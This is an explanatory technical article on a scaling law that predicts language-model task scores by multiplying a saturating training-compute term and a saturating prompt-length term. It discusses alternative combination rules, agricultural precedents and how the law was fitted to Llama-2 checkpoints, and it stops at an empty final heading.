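# Predicting task scores from training compute and context length with a product of saturating terms

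## Training compute, prompts and task scores

A language model is a neural network that reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training one can cost a great deal, so researchers try to predict in advance how good it will be. Their main tool is the scaling law, a formula fitted to measurements of existing models and then applied to others. Most scaling laws predict training loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. People who choose between models tend to care more about task scores, such as the share of arithmetic problems a model solves or how close its translations come to human ones. These scores depend on both the model's training and the prompt, the text the user types in. Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula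 that covers both by multiplying a term for training compute by a term for prompt length.

### Training compute

The parameters of a model are the numbers inside it that training adjusts. The network processes a very large body of text, and after each batch an algorithm changes the parameters slightly so that the actual next tokens become more probable. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens, the usual estimate of training compute is

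C = 6ND

where C counts floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions and multiplications.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) derived the factor of 6 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When the network processes a token, each of its N parameters takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change during training, takes about twice as many, or 4N. Their N excludes the embedding parameters, a table that converts tokens into lists of numbers, because the trends were cleaner without them.

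The running example is Meta's Llama-2-7B, which has 6.48 billion non-embedding parameters. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports 2 trillion training tokens, so C is 6 × (6.48 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12), or about 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP.

The estimate is rough but accurate enough to use. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, counted the operations component by component for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and got totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. The estimate omits attention, the step in which the network compares each token with the earlier ones, and the computation this takes grows with the length of the text. By Kaplan and colleagues' expression, attention adds about 8 percent to the forward pass of Llama-2-7B on a sequence of 4,096 tokens. The exact definition of N also seems to matter little. Lourie,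 Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tried six ways of counting parameters in small models and got a reasonable scaling law from each, but how thoroughly they tuned training settings such as the learning rate did matter.

### Power laws in training loss

A power law is a relation of the form y = k·x^(−a). Each doubling of x shrinks y by the same factor, and the plot on logarithmic axes is a straight line with slope −a. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss follows power laws in parameters, data and compute over many orders of magnitude. The exponents are small. For parameters, a is about 0.076, so a model with twice as many has 0.95 times the loss. For compute, a is about 0.050, so halving the loss would take roughly a million times the compute.

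Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and fitted a formula with a floor:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The 1.69 in Hoffmann and colleagues' fit is the loss due to the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and the training data only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this advice, concluding that both should grow equally. Their 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla then beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same training compute. Such fits describe the range over which researchers made them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for treating a scaling law as a local empirical model, since the slope can differ from one regime to another.

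A formula that takes only C as input ignores how a developer divided the compute between parameters and data. Llama-2-7B was trained on about 309 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula gives a sense of how much this matters, although its constants were fitted to their data, not Meta's. It predicts a loss of 2.03 for Llama-2-7B and 2.02 for a model with the same C but Chinchilla's ratio, which would have about 25 billion parameters and half a trillion training tokens. The difference becomes substantial only at extreme ratios. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 13 trillion tokens, again with the same C, has a predicted loss of 2.13. For models of ordinary proportions, C alone is therefore a fair summary of training, at least for loss.

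### Why a task score is a different target

Loss is averaged over every token in a large body of text and changes smoothly, while a task score usually counts whole answers as right or wrong. A task score lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot follow a rising power law for long. On multiple-choice questions it also has a lower level set by guessing, which is 0.25 with four options. A small model can stay at that level while its loss falls steadily, and scores in that range don't show when improvement will begin.

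One way round this is to predict the loss first and then convert it into a score. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, did so with the curve

Err(L) = ε − k·exp(−γL)

where Err is the share of wrong answers and ε, k and γ are constants to fit. The error approaches ε when the loss is high and falls as the loss falls, down to a limit that the irreducible loss sets. With it they predicted the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to within one percentage point, from experiments that used a twentieth of the compute. But this was an average over 17 tasks that they had picked out of 46 because a small model already scored at least 10 points above chance on each. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to all 46 and found smooth, predictable improvement on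 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the rest the scores were noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, or at some point got worse as the loss improved.

Other researchers have predicted scores directly from compute. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) fitted S-shaped curves to two large collections of tasks, using an adjusted compute figure derived from each model's estimated loss. The mean error was 6 percentage points when extrapolating across a tenfold increase in compute. Single tasks were again harder to predict than the averages.

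Models with nearly identical loss can also differ substantially in task performance, as in a 2023 result by Liu and others cited in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026). The test's set-up also matters. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies that used CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, with different numbers of answer choices and other differences in set-up. The score rose smoothly as loss fell in one study but went up and down in the other.

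Scores also vary widely with the prompt, which is all the text that a model receives as input. Montgomery and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B on a set of common-sense questions. The model scored 0.376 when the prompt contained only the question, 0.489 with one solved example before the question, and 0.536 with seven. Llama-2-13B, which took about twice the training compute, scored 0.453 with only the question. On this task, adding one example raised the smaller model's score more than roughly doubling the training compute did. A law that predicts scores from C alone cannot account for this effect.

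### Demonstrations

A solved example in the prompt is called a demonstration, or a "shot". Including demonstrations became standard with GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model. Brown, Mann and colleagues tested it with three kinds of prompt in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). A zero-shot prompt has an instruction and the question. A one-shot prompt adds one demonstration, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as fit in the context window, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3. The model's parameters stay fixed, so any gain from the demonstrations comes from processing them in the prompt. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 0.643 zero-shot, 0.680 one-shot and 0.712 few-shot.

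In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct answers in demonstrations with random ones and found that scores on classification and multiple-choice tasks barely dropped, across 12 models. The demonstrations helped by showing the set of possible answers, the kind of text to expect and the format. A model can pick up much of that from one or two demonstrations, which would explain why the first few tend to help most. On translation into English, Llama-2-7B scored 0.031 with no demonstrations, 0.147 with one and 0.156 with fifteen. Arithmetic may be different, since a worked solution also shows a method, and Min and colleagues' result does not settle that case.

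Brown and colleagues also trained smaller versions of GPT-3 and found that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores often widened as the models grew. They based this partly on an average over 42 benchmarks, which they warned against treating as a rigorous measure. Still, the result suggests that how much examples in the prompt improve a score depends on the model.

### Prompt length and context limit

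Prompt length, which Montgomery and colleagues write as n_pmt, is the number of tokens in the prompt. They increased it by adding up to 511 demonstrations, so a longer prompt in their data contains more solved examples. The context limit, n_ctx, is the longest sequence the model was trained to handle, which is 4,096 tokens for Llama-2-7B as released. The model's answer also takes up positions in the sequence but is not included in n_pmt, so a prompt that barely fits within the limit can still leave too little room for the answer.

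Past the limit, models of this kind handle even recent text badly. *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) measured the perplexity of the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, which has a limit of 2,048 tokens, on longer passages from books. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. It was 7.20 at 2,048 tokens and more than 1,000 at 4,096, about as bad as an untrained model's. Such a model fails on a question at position 3,000 even when the evidence for the answer is at position 2,900.

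The cause is how the network represents order. Llama models use rotary position embedding, which groups the numbers representing each token into pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Some pairs rotate much faster than others. As a result, the strength of attention between two tokens depends on the distance between them. Training keeps these strengths reasonable for the distances that occur in the training text, but does not constrain them at longer distances. Chen and colleagues fitted curves of the same mathematical form that stayed between about −1 and 1 up to a distance of 2,048, and found that they could exceed 8,000 at longer distances.

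Their remedy, position interpolation, compresses the positions of a long text into the range the model was trained on. To extend the limit from L to L′, it replaces position m with m·L/L′, so in an extension from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, position 8,000 becomes 2,000. The model then trains on long text for about 1,000 steps to adapt to the tighter spacing. After this, LLaMA's perplexity at 8,192 tokens was 6.95, better than the unmodified model's at 2,048. Without the rescaling, 10,000 steps of training on long text increased the usable length only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens.

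Squeezing every position equally blurs the order of neighbouring tokens, which the fast-turning pairs encode. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) therefore rescales only the slow pairs in full, leaves the fast ones unchanged, and applies a mixture to those in between. It also adjusts how sharply attention concentrates on a few tokens. Peng and colleagues extended Llama 2's context to 64k tokens (a k is 1,024) in 400 training steps, using about 1.7 billion tokens, or less than 0.1% of the original training data. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) describes a variant that does better on texts longer than those used in the extension training.

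A researcher can raise a model's context limit many times over while barely changing its training compute C, and then test prompts far longer than the original model could take. Montgomery and colleagues did this with Llama 2 to find out whether a single formula can predict a task score from both the training compute and the prompt.

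## The product formula and the argument for it

Montgomery and colleagues predict a task score P by multiplying three factors:

P = [1 − exp(−A·(C/C^c)^α)] × [1 − exp(−B·(n_pmt/n^c)^β)] × limit penalty

Here exp(x) means e^x. The first bracket is the compute factor, which rises with training compute C. The second is the context factor, which rises with prompt length n_pmt. The limit penalty should be close to 1 when the prompt fits within the context limit n_ctx and close to 0 when it exceeds that limit.

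The other six symbols are constants, which Montgomery and colleagues fit separately for each task. C^c and n^c are reference amounts of compute and prompt tokens (the c is a label, not an exponent), and dividing by them turns C and n_pmt into ratios. The exponents α and β set how strongly each factor responds to its input. A and B set each factor's value when its input equals the reference amount.

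The formula has fewer moving parts than it seems. A and C^c enter only through the combination A/(C^c)^α, so a single constant a can replace them, and b can replace B and n^c in the same way. For a prompt within the limit, writing n for n_pmt, this leaves

P = f(C) × g(n), with f(C) = 1 − exp(−a·C^α) and g(n) = 1 − exp(−b·n^β)

### The saturating terms

Both factors have the form 1 − exp(−x). When x is small, this is close to x, because exp(−x) = 1 − x + x²/2 − … and the terms after x are very small. At x = 0.1, the value is 0.095. A model with little training therefore has a compute factor of about a·C^α, which is a power law, and doubling its compute multiplies the factor by about 2^α. As x grows, the curve levels off. It is 0.63 when x is 1, 0.95 when x is 3 and 0.993 when x is 5, and it never reaches 1. Montgomery and colleagues chose the exponential because this limit keeps predicted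 scores below the maximum possible.

Another curve with a ceiling of 1 is 1 − a·x^(−α), whose shortfall shrinks as a power law. Loss approaches its floor in the same way in the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. With an exponent of 0.25, close to the values fitted for compute, going from 0.90 to 0.99 takes 16 times the input on the exponential curve and 10,000 times on the power-law curve. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 takes another factor of 5 on the exponential curve and another factor of 10,000 on the power-law curve. The exponential is therefore an optimistic choice for extrapolating to much larger models. However, the power-law curve turns negative when the input is small, so it cannot describe weak models.

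The exponent also decides how a factor starts out. The slope of the context factor is

g′(n) = b·β·n^(β−1)·exp(−b·n^β)

If β is 1 or less, each additional token adds less than the one before. If β is above 1, the curve is S-shaped, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. Montgomery and colleagues fitted a β below 1 for arithmetic and above 1 for common-sense questions and translation.

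Some of the formula's predictions come from these shapes rather than from data. The formula gives every task a ceiling of 1, even translation, where a score of 1 would require the model to reproduce the reference translation exactly. The predicted score falls to 0 as either input approaches 0, although a model can score above 0 on multiple-choice questions by guessing. In practice, the prompt length n_pmt is never 0, because it counts the question as well as the demonstrations.

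### The limit penalty

Montgomery and colleagues print the penalty as σ(n_pmt − n_ctx). The symbol σ usually stands for the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1 as z increases. If σ means that here, the printed expression is backwards. With a context limit of 4,096 tokens, a 1,000-token prompt fits but gives z = −3,096 and a factor of practically 0, while a 5,000-token prompt exceeds the limit and gives a factor of practically 1.

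The stated purpose is the opposite. Montgomery and colleagues reason that once the prompt exceeds the limit, every token of the answer falls at a position the model cannot handle, so the score should collapse. σ(n_ctx − n_pmt) would produce that collapse. The printed version is almost certainly a misprint and not the formula used in the fit, because a formula that predicted zero for every prompt within the limit would miss Llama-2-7B's common-sense scores by around 0.4 or 0.5, and the average error on that task was 0.037.

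With the sign corrected, the penalty drops from 0.99 to 0.01 over about nine tokens, because the formula has no constant for the width of the transition. A more gradual version would use σ((n_ctx − n_pmt)/w) and fit w. But a sharp drop is realistic. On RULER, a set of synthetic tests of finding information in long texts, Montgomery and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B as released scored 0.82 at its limit of 4k tokens and 0 at 8k.

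The step may still come slightly too late to leave room for the answer. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, the generated answers averaged 172 tokens. A typical answer to a prompt that ends 100 tokens short of the limit would therefore run over, but the prompt gets no penalty.

### What a product implies

Montgomery and colleagues multiply the compute and context terms because they consider the two "complementary, not additive". They argue that a severe shortage of one limits the benefit of the other, and that more context helps only as far as the model can use it. A product expresses this idea, but it also assumes much more.

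Both factors are below 1, so their product, the predicted score, is always below the smaller factor. If the compute factor is 0.3, for example, the predicted score cannot exceed 0.3 with any prompt. The same limit applies if the context factor is 0.3, however good the model is.

The absolute gain from context grows with compute. Lengthening the prompt from n₁ to n₂ tokens adds f(C) × [g(n₂) − g(n₁)] to the score, which is larger for a better-trained model. In terms of derivatives, the effect of compute on the gain from context is

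∂²P/∂C∂n = f′(C) × g′(n)

Both slopes are positive, so the two inputs are complements everywhere. There is no level of training beyond which demonstrations start to matter less.

The formula, however, predicts the same percentage gain from context for every model, because the ratio of a model's scores at context lengths n₁ and n₂ is g(n₂)/g(n₁), which does not depend on C. Seven demonstrations raised Llama-2-7B's common-sense score by 43 percent. According to the formula, prompts of the same lengths would raise any other model's score by 43 percent, provided they stay within its context limit. Likewise, extra training would raise the score by the same percentage with any prompt.

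The bottleneck argument gives a reason to expect a cap on the score and a growing absolute gain, but not the constant percentage gain that distinguishes a product from other formulas.

### Other ways to combine two inputs

In an invented example, a small model scores 0.20 with a short prompt and 0.25 with a long one, and a large model scores 0.40 with the short prompt. Different rules for combining compute and context give different predictions from these three scores for the large model with the long prompt.

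Suppose a long prompt raises one model's score, P, from 0.20 to 0.25. If P is the sum of a compute term f and a context term g, the same prompt also adds 0.05 to the score of a model trained with different compute. If P is the product of the two terms, the prompt raises both scores by 25 percent. A third option is to model the log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), as the sum of a compute term and a context term, in which case the prompt multiplies both models' odds by 4/3.

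Two more rules combine shortfalls. The first multiplies them. The small model is 0.80 short of a perfect score with the short prompt and 0.75 short with the long one, so under this rule the long prompt cuts any model's shortfall by a sixteenth. The second rule adds a training shortfall and a context shortfall, then converts the total, h, into a score with P = 1/(1 + h). The three known scores correspond to h = 4, 3 and 1.5, so the long prompt lowers h by 1.

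| Rule | Effect of the long prompt on either model | Predicted score | Gain for the large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of shortfalls | Shortfall falls by 1/16 | 0.438 | 0.038 |
| Sum | Score rises by 0.05 | 0.450 | 0.050 |
| Sum of log-odds | Odds rise by a third | 0.471 | 0.071 |
| Product | Score rises by 25% | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| Sum of shortfalls, saturated once | h falls by 1 | 0.667 | 0.267 |
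| Minimum | None unless the prompt is the bottleneck | Cannot match the known scores | – |

The minimum is the strictest kind of bottleneck. It sets P equal to the smaller of f and g, so only one input matters at any given point. In the example, a longer prompt and a larger model each raise the score above 0.20, but a minimum allows only one of those improvements. These three scores rule out the minimum, at least as a law for this average.

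The sum of saturated shortfalls comes from Bryant and Liu (2026), who proposed it in *Practical Scaling Laws* as a formula for loss:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h)

E is the irreducible loss, and L₀ is the loss of an untrained model that gives every token the same probability. The total h is the sum of terms for too few parameters, too little training and too little distinct data relative to the model's size. If any one term becomes very large, h/(1 + h) approaches 1 and the loss approaches L₀, however small the other terms are. So a formula can represent a severe bottleneck without multiplying its terms. Rescaling the loss so that L₀ becomes a score of 0 and E a score of 1 gives the 1/(1 + h) in the example.

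Bryant and Liu tested their formula on nine sets of training runs, holding out either the runs with the most compute or those with the most data. It had a lower error than all five established formulas in 16 of the 18 tests. This is good evidence that the formula predicts loss, but the tests didn't involve task scores or prompts.

They also tried 1 − exp(−h) in place of h/(1 + h) and found that the two performed comparably. With this alternative, the score is P = exp(−h). Because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, the added shortfalls become a product of two factors again, and the prediction for the large model returns to 0.50 from 0.667. Whether a formula adds or multiplies therefore depends partly on how it is written. It is more useful to ask how the gain from context changes as models improve.

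Distinguishing a sum from a product requires models whose scores are far apart. If the better model in the example had scored 0.24 with the short prompt instead of 0.40, the sum would predict 0.29 with the long prompt and the product 0.30. When two models are that close, the wrong type of formula can fit almost as well as the right one. Llama-2-13B had a similar lead, about 20 percent, over Llama-2-7B on common-sense questions without demonstrations.

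The two rules differ much more for strong models. For a model that scores 0.80 with the short prompt, the product predicts a perfect 1.00 with the long one, while the sum of log-odds predicts 0.84. For a model that scores 0.85 with the short prompt, the product predicts an impossible score, because 25 percent more would exceed 1.

### Complements or substitutes

Montgomery and colleagues argue for a product because a model needs both training compute and context to score above zero. This argument supports three other formulas equally well. A minimum and a saturated sum of shortfalls also give a score of zero when either input is missing, as does a sum of log-odds if its terms can fall without limit.

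The minimum may still hold for single questions. *Integrating the production functions of Liebig, Michaelis–Menten, Mitscherlich and Liebscher* (Nijland, Schouls and Goudriaan, 2008) describes a similar situation in crops. A shortage of nutrients may limit growth on a clear day and a shortage of light on a cloudy one. The harvest is the sum of growth over many days, so it responds gradually to fertiliser even if growth on each day has a single limit. Similarly, a task score is an average over many questions, some of which may be beyond the model while others only need a clearer prompt.

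Looking at individual questions also shows how the sum and the product disagree. Suppose that neither a larger model nor a longer prompt ever spoils an answer that was already right. Of the questions that the small model gets wrong with the short prompt, some need only the long prompt, some need only the large model, some need both, and some could be solved with either. The large model with the long prompt then scores 0.45 (the sum's prediction), plus the share of all questions that need both improvements, minus the share that either would solve. The product's prediction of 0.50 is right only if the first share exceeds the second by 0.05. The bottleneck argument doesn't determine this difference, or even guarantee that it is positive.

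Some questions surely need both training compute and context. A worked solution to an arithmetic problem is little help to a model that cannot carry out the steps, and a very weak model may not pick up the pattern in its demonstrations at all. This is the strong point in Montgomery and colleagues' case, and GPT-3 gives it some support, since the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores often widened as the models grew. A widening gap is evidence against a plain sum but does not favour a product in particular, because other rules in the table also predict it, at least while scores are low.

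But training can also do some of what demonstrations do. Min and colleagues found that much of the benefit of demonstrations on classification and multiple-choice tasks comes from showing the format and the possible answers. A model that has already learned to answer in the right format without demonstrations has less to gain from them, so training and context are substitutes on these tasks.

The product does not allow for this, and some of its consequences are hard to accept. If seven demonstrations raise every model's score on the common-sense questions by 43 percent, then no model can score above 0.70 without demonstrations, because a 43 percent increase from 0.70 already reaches the maximum of 1. In translation, Llama-2-7B scored about a fifth as high without demonstrations as with fifteen, and the formula implies the same ratio for any model, however well trained. It seems much more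 likely that a better model would need less evidence to identify the task as translation.

Instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good replies, is an obvious substitute for demonstrations. Montgomery and colleagues expect that it might improve scores on prompts without demonstrations, and suggest that a new fit would reflect this in a higher value of A. But A is part of the compute factor, so raising it increases the score by the same percentage at every prompt length. If instruction tuning mainly helps on prompts without demonstrations, the constants in the context factor have to change instead.

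A sum of log-odds can accommodate both patterns. With P = σ(u(C) + v(n)), where u and v rise with their inputs, the effect of compute on the gain from context is

∂²P/∂C∂n = P(1 − P)(1 − 2P) × u′(C) × v′(n)

This is positive while P is below 0.5 and negative above it, so context becomes more valuable as a poor model improves and less valuable as a good one approaches the ceiling. This is only one possible pattern, and the turning point at 0.5 comes from the mathematics rather than from observation. But it shows how researchers could find that compute and context are complements when they study weak models and substitutes when they study strong models on the same task. Nearly all of the Llama-2 scores quoted so far are below 0.5.

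The formula also assumes that context stays relevant as it grows, because it includes the prompt's length but not its content. A thousand tokens of solved examples count the same as a thousand tokens of unrelated text. Montgomery and colleagues state this assumption, and they met it by lengthening prompts with demonstrations from the same datasets as the questions.

### Precedents in agriculture and fine-tuning

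Agronomists have worked with nearly the same formula for over a century. It goes back to the German agronomist Eilhard Alfred Mitscherlich, and in 1918 Baule extended it to several nutrients at once. A botanist writing in *Svensk botanisk tidskrift* (1924) set out its two assumptions. One is that each factor acts independently of the others. The other is that an extra unit of a nutrient raises the yield in proportion to the distance that remains to the maximum. In symbols, for a yield y, an amount x of one nutrient, a maximum M and a constant c,

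dy/dx = c·(M − y), which gives y = M·(1 − exp(−c·x)) if the yield starts from zero

With two nutrients acting independently, the saturating terms multiply:

y = M·(1 − exp(−c₁·x₁))·(1 − exp(−c₂·x₂))

This is the Mitscherlich–Baule equation. When M is 1, it is identical to Montgomery and colleagues' formula with both exponents equal to 1 and no limit penalty. The 1924 botanist accepted the equation as a useful approximation but objected to treating it as a law of nature, and warned that a reasonable fit to experimental curves did not make either assumption probable.

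Its main rival is the law of the minimum, associated with the chemist Justus von Liebig, in which only the scarcest nutrient limits the yield. Frank, Beattie and Embleton, in *A comparison of alternative crop response models*, tested three formulas on corn grown with varying amounts of nitrogen and phosphorus, and their results supported Mitscherlich–Baule. Their version of the minimum used straight lines. Paris (1992), in *The von Liebig Hypothesis*, instead tested a minimum of Mitscherlich curves, in which each nutrient has diminishing returns but only the scarcest one counts. According to Chambers and Lichtenberg (1994), in *A Nonparametric Approach to the von Liebig-Paris Technology*, Paris used the same data as Frank and colleagues, and his tests rejected Mitscherlich–Baule at the 5 percent level but did not reject the curved minimum. *The Return of von Liebig's "Law of the Minimum"*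 describes a further comparison on corn and cotton, with nitrogen and irrigation water as the inputs, in which the minimum again did better.

A rival formula fit the same corn data better than the product did once it used a better-shaped curve for each nutrient. The same could easily happen with language models. A sum or a minimum may fit poorly because of the curve chosen for compute or context, in which case the poor fit is little evidence about how the two combine. Chambers and Lichtenberg's own analysis had a different limit. They found plateaus in corn yields from a Maryland experiment, but the experiment varied only the applied nitrogen, so they could not test whether one nutrient can replace another.

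Nijland and colleagues argue that the rival crop formulas are special cases of a single model. One of these cases adds reciprocals:

1/r = 1/r_max + 1/(α_N·N) + 1/(α_P·P)

In this equation r is the growth rate, r_max is its maximum, N and P are the amounts of nitrogen and phosphorus in the soil, and α_N and α_P measure how readily the crop responds to each. Multiplying through by r_max and rearranging gives r/r_max = 1/(1 + h), where h is the sum of two shortfalls. This is the rule that gave 0.667 in the invented example. Nijland and colleagues point out that nutrients can interact even without an interaction term in the equation. Here, phosphorus makes nitrogen more useful. Adding a multiplicative term moves the model towards Mitscherlich's curve, and making nutrients so scarce that the crop uses them up moves it towards Liebig's minimum. They consider an intermediate form the most suitable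 for most field data.

A comparison closer to language models comes from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), who studied fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on examples of one task, in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*. They took models of 1 to 16 billion parameters and asked how the size of the model combines with the number of fine-tuning examples. Their multiplicative law is

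L = A/(X^α·D_f^β) + E

where L is the perplexity, X is the size of the model (or another factor, such as the amount of its original training data) and D_f is the number of fine-tuning examples. The additive law has a separate term for each, A/X^α + B/D_f^β + E. On English–German translation, the multiplicative law predicted held-out results with an average error of 0.0048 when the size of the model varied, compared with 0.0079 for the additive one. When the amount of original training data varied, the errors were 0.0068 and 0.0069. Zhang and colleagues judged that the two laws perform similarly and kept the multiplicative one for its slightly lower error.

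Zhang and colleagues' result counts against Montgomery and colleagues' product, even though both laws multiply terms, because the terms Zhang and colleagues multiply are shortfalls. In their law, a large enough model brings the perplexity down to its floor E even with few examples, so plenty of one input makes up for a lack of the other. Extra examples also lower the perplexity by less in a larger model, whereas under the additive law they lower it equally in all models. To the extent that their data support multiplication, they suggest that model size and fine-tuning data are substitutes.

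## The Llama-2 experiment and how the curve was fitted

Montgomery and colleagues fitted their formula to task scores from models with different amounts of training, each tested at many prompt lengths. They used 12 checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters). These were six versions each of Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, with context limits of 4k, 8k, 16k, 32k, 64k and 128k tokens. They tested each checkpoint on the same questions ten times, with 0, 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63, 127, 255 and 511 demonstrations in the prompt.

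### The checkpoints

The 4k versions are the models as Meta released them. Montgomery and colleagues made the 8k, 16k and 32k versions with YaRN, training for 400 steps on PG-19, a collection of books. Each step used 64 sequences, each as long as the new context limit. For the 8k version, this comes to 400 × 64 × 8,192, or about 210 million tokens. They took the 64k and 128k versions from Peng and colleagues, who developed YaRN.

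Even the longest extension raised training compute by less than 0.2 percent, so the 12 checkpoints have practically two values of C, 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP for the smaller model and 1.5 × 10^23 for the larger. The fit therefore covers only a factor of 1.96 in compute. *Context Scaling* (Qiu, 2026) describes the law as fitting in-distribution scores across three orders of magnitude of training compute, but that range comes from a separate test on models that the fit did not include.

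Prompt length varies far more, from under a hundred tokens to tens of thousands. But a checkpoint with a high limit may not use a long prompt well. Montgomery and colleagues checked this with RULER's 13 long-text tasks, using 100 instances of each at each length. The 128k version of Llama-2-7B scored 0.78 at 4k tokens, 0.44 at 32k and 0.13 at 128k. Versions also tended to score lower at their own limit than versions with a higher limit did at the same length. At 8k tokens, for example, the 8k version scored 0.59 and the 128k version 0.66. Montgomery and colleagues called the extension "somewhat effective". The product formula cannot represent this gradual decline in scores, because the context limit enters it only as a cutoff.

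### The questions

Montgomery and colleagues report 65,500 test instances, where each instance is one prompt. The prompts come from 6,550 different questions (3,550 for arithmetic, 1,750 for common sense and 1,250 for translation), each asked with ten different numbers of demonstrations. With 12 checkpoints, the total is 786,000 answers.

The arithmetic questions come from four datasets. GSM8K, MATH and AQUA-RAT supply 250 each. The other 2,800 are from DeepMind Mathematics, a set of short machine-generated problems, with 50 from each of its 56 categories. The published score averages over all questions, so this experiment's findings about "arithmetic reasoning" are mostly about DeepMind Mathematics, which makes up 79 percent of the score. The word problems of GSM8K make up only 7 percent.

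For common sense, Montgomery and colleagues list eight multiple-choice datasets on everyday physics, social situations, school science and similar subjects. They describe taking 250 test questions from each, which would give 2,000, but they report 1,750. The total of 65,500 adds up only with the lower figure, so they may not have used one of the listed datasets, though it isn't clear which.

The translation task has 250 sentences in each of five languages (German, French, Hindi, Czech and Russian) to be translated into English. It is scored with BLEU-4, which measures how many of a translation's sequences of one to four words also occur in a reference translation. The other two tasks are scored by the number of correct answers. On most arithmetic questions, a model could write up to 400 tokens, and only its final answer counted. On AQUA-RAT and the common-sense sets, it could write at most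 five tokens, enough to name an option but not to reason about it.

Montgomery and colleagues excluded instances longer than 256 tokens and randomly drew 511 training examples from each dataset, or from each category of DeepMind Mathematics. They used these examples as demonstrations for questions from the same source, so a GSM8K question came with solved GSM8K problems. A prompt with 511 demonstrations uses the whole pool. Because prompt length and the number of demonstrations always increase together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

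### From answers to records

Montgomery and colleagues fitted the curve to averages rather than individual answers. For each task, they grouped the results by checkpoint and number of demonstrations, then averaged the prompt lengths and scores within each group. Each group became one record containing training compute, average prompt length, context limit and average score. Twelve checkpoints and ten demonstration counts give 120 records per task.

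Averaging scores across datasets is a problem near the context limit because their demonstrations differ in length. A demonstration from CommonsenseQA averages 50 tokens, and one from HellaSwag, where the model picks the likeliest continuation of a passage, averages 153. With 63 demonstrations, a CommonsenseQA prompt has about 3,200 tokens and fits into the 4k version of a model, but a HellaSwag prompt has about 9,800 tokens and does not fit. The average score for this setting therefore combines results from prompts on which the model works normally and prompts on which it fails completely. Llama-2-7B's average common-sense score in this setting was 0.302, compared with 0.527 at 31 demonstrations.

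The formula uses a single average length for the record, and its penalty is nearly all or nothing, so it predicts either a normal score or almost zero. Both are wrong. The same happens at 127 demonstrations with the 8k versions, at 255 with the 16k versions and at 511 with the 32k versions. Counting both model sizes, each task has eight such boundary records.

### The search for the constants

Montgomery and colleagues fitted the formula by searching for values of its six constants that bring its predictions close to the 120 records. They searched broadly first and then locally, using SciPy, a free Python library for scientific computing, for both stages. A local search alone starts from one guess and keeps making small changes that reduce the error, so it can get stuck at values that no small change improves, even when much better values exist elsewhere.

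The broad search is differential evolution, a method that Storn and Price (1997), in *Differential Evolution*, proposed for functions that may be nonlinear and have no usable slope. It keeps a population of candidates, each of which is a complete set of six constants. In the default version in SciPy, the population has 15 candidates per constant, or 90 here, spread over the allowed ranges. The algorithm then takes each candidate in turn and tries to improve on it:

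1. It picks two other candidates at random, subtracts one from the other, and multiplies the difference by a number F between 0.5 and 1.
2. It adds the result to the best candidate found so far, which gives a mutant.
3. It builds a trial candidate that takes each constant from the mutant with a probability of 0.7 and otherwise from the original candidate. At least one constant always comes from the mutant.
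4. It computes the error of the trial. If this is lower than the original candidate's, the trial takes its place.

Suppose the best candidate has α = 0.30, the two random ones have 0.40 and 0.20, and F is 0.5. The mutant then has α = 0.30 + 0.5 × (0.40 − 0.20) = 0.40. Early on, the candidates are far apart, so the steps are large. As the candidates gather around a good solution, the steps shrink automatically. The search stops when all candidates have nearly the same error, or after 1,000 rounds. It is partly random and isn't guaranteed to find the best solution, but it is much less likely to get stuck than a search from one starting point.

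Differential evolution needs a range for every constant. Montgomery and colleagues used the same ranges for all three tasks: 0 to 100 for A and B, 0 to 10 for α and β, 0 to 10^30 for C^c, and 0 to 131,072 for n^c. The range for C^c may have influenced its fitted values more than the scores did, unless the search used a logarithmic scale. If the starting candidates are spread evenly from 0 to 10^30, about 99 percent of them have a C^c above 10^28, which is tens of thousands of times the training compute of either Llama model. All three fitted values were also above 10^28.

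The second stage uses SciPy's curve_fit, which starts from the best candidate and minimises the sum of squared residuals (observed score minus predicted score). At each step, it approximates the formula near the current constants with one that is linear in them, finds the change that would reduce the sum most, and applies it. Because the residuals are squared, one miss of 0.10 counts as much as a hundred misses of 0.01.

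### Unreported choices

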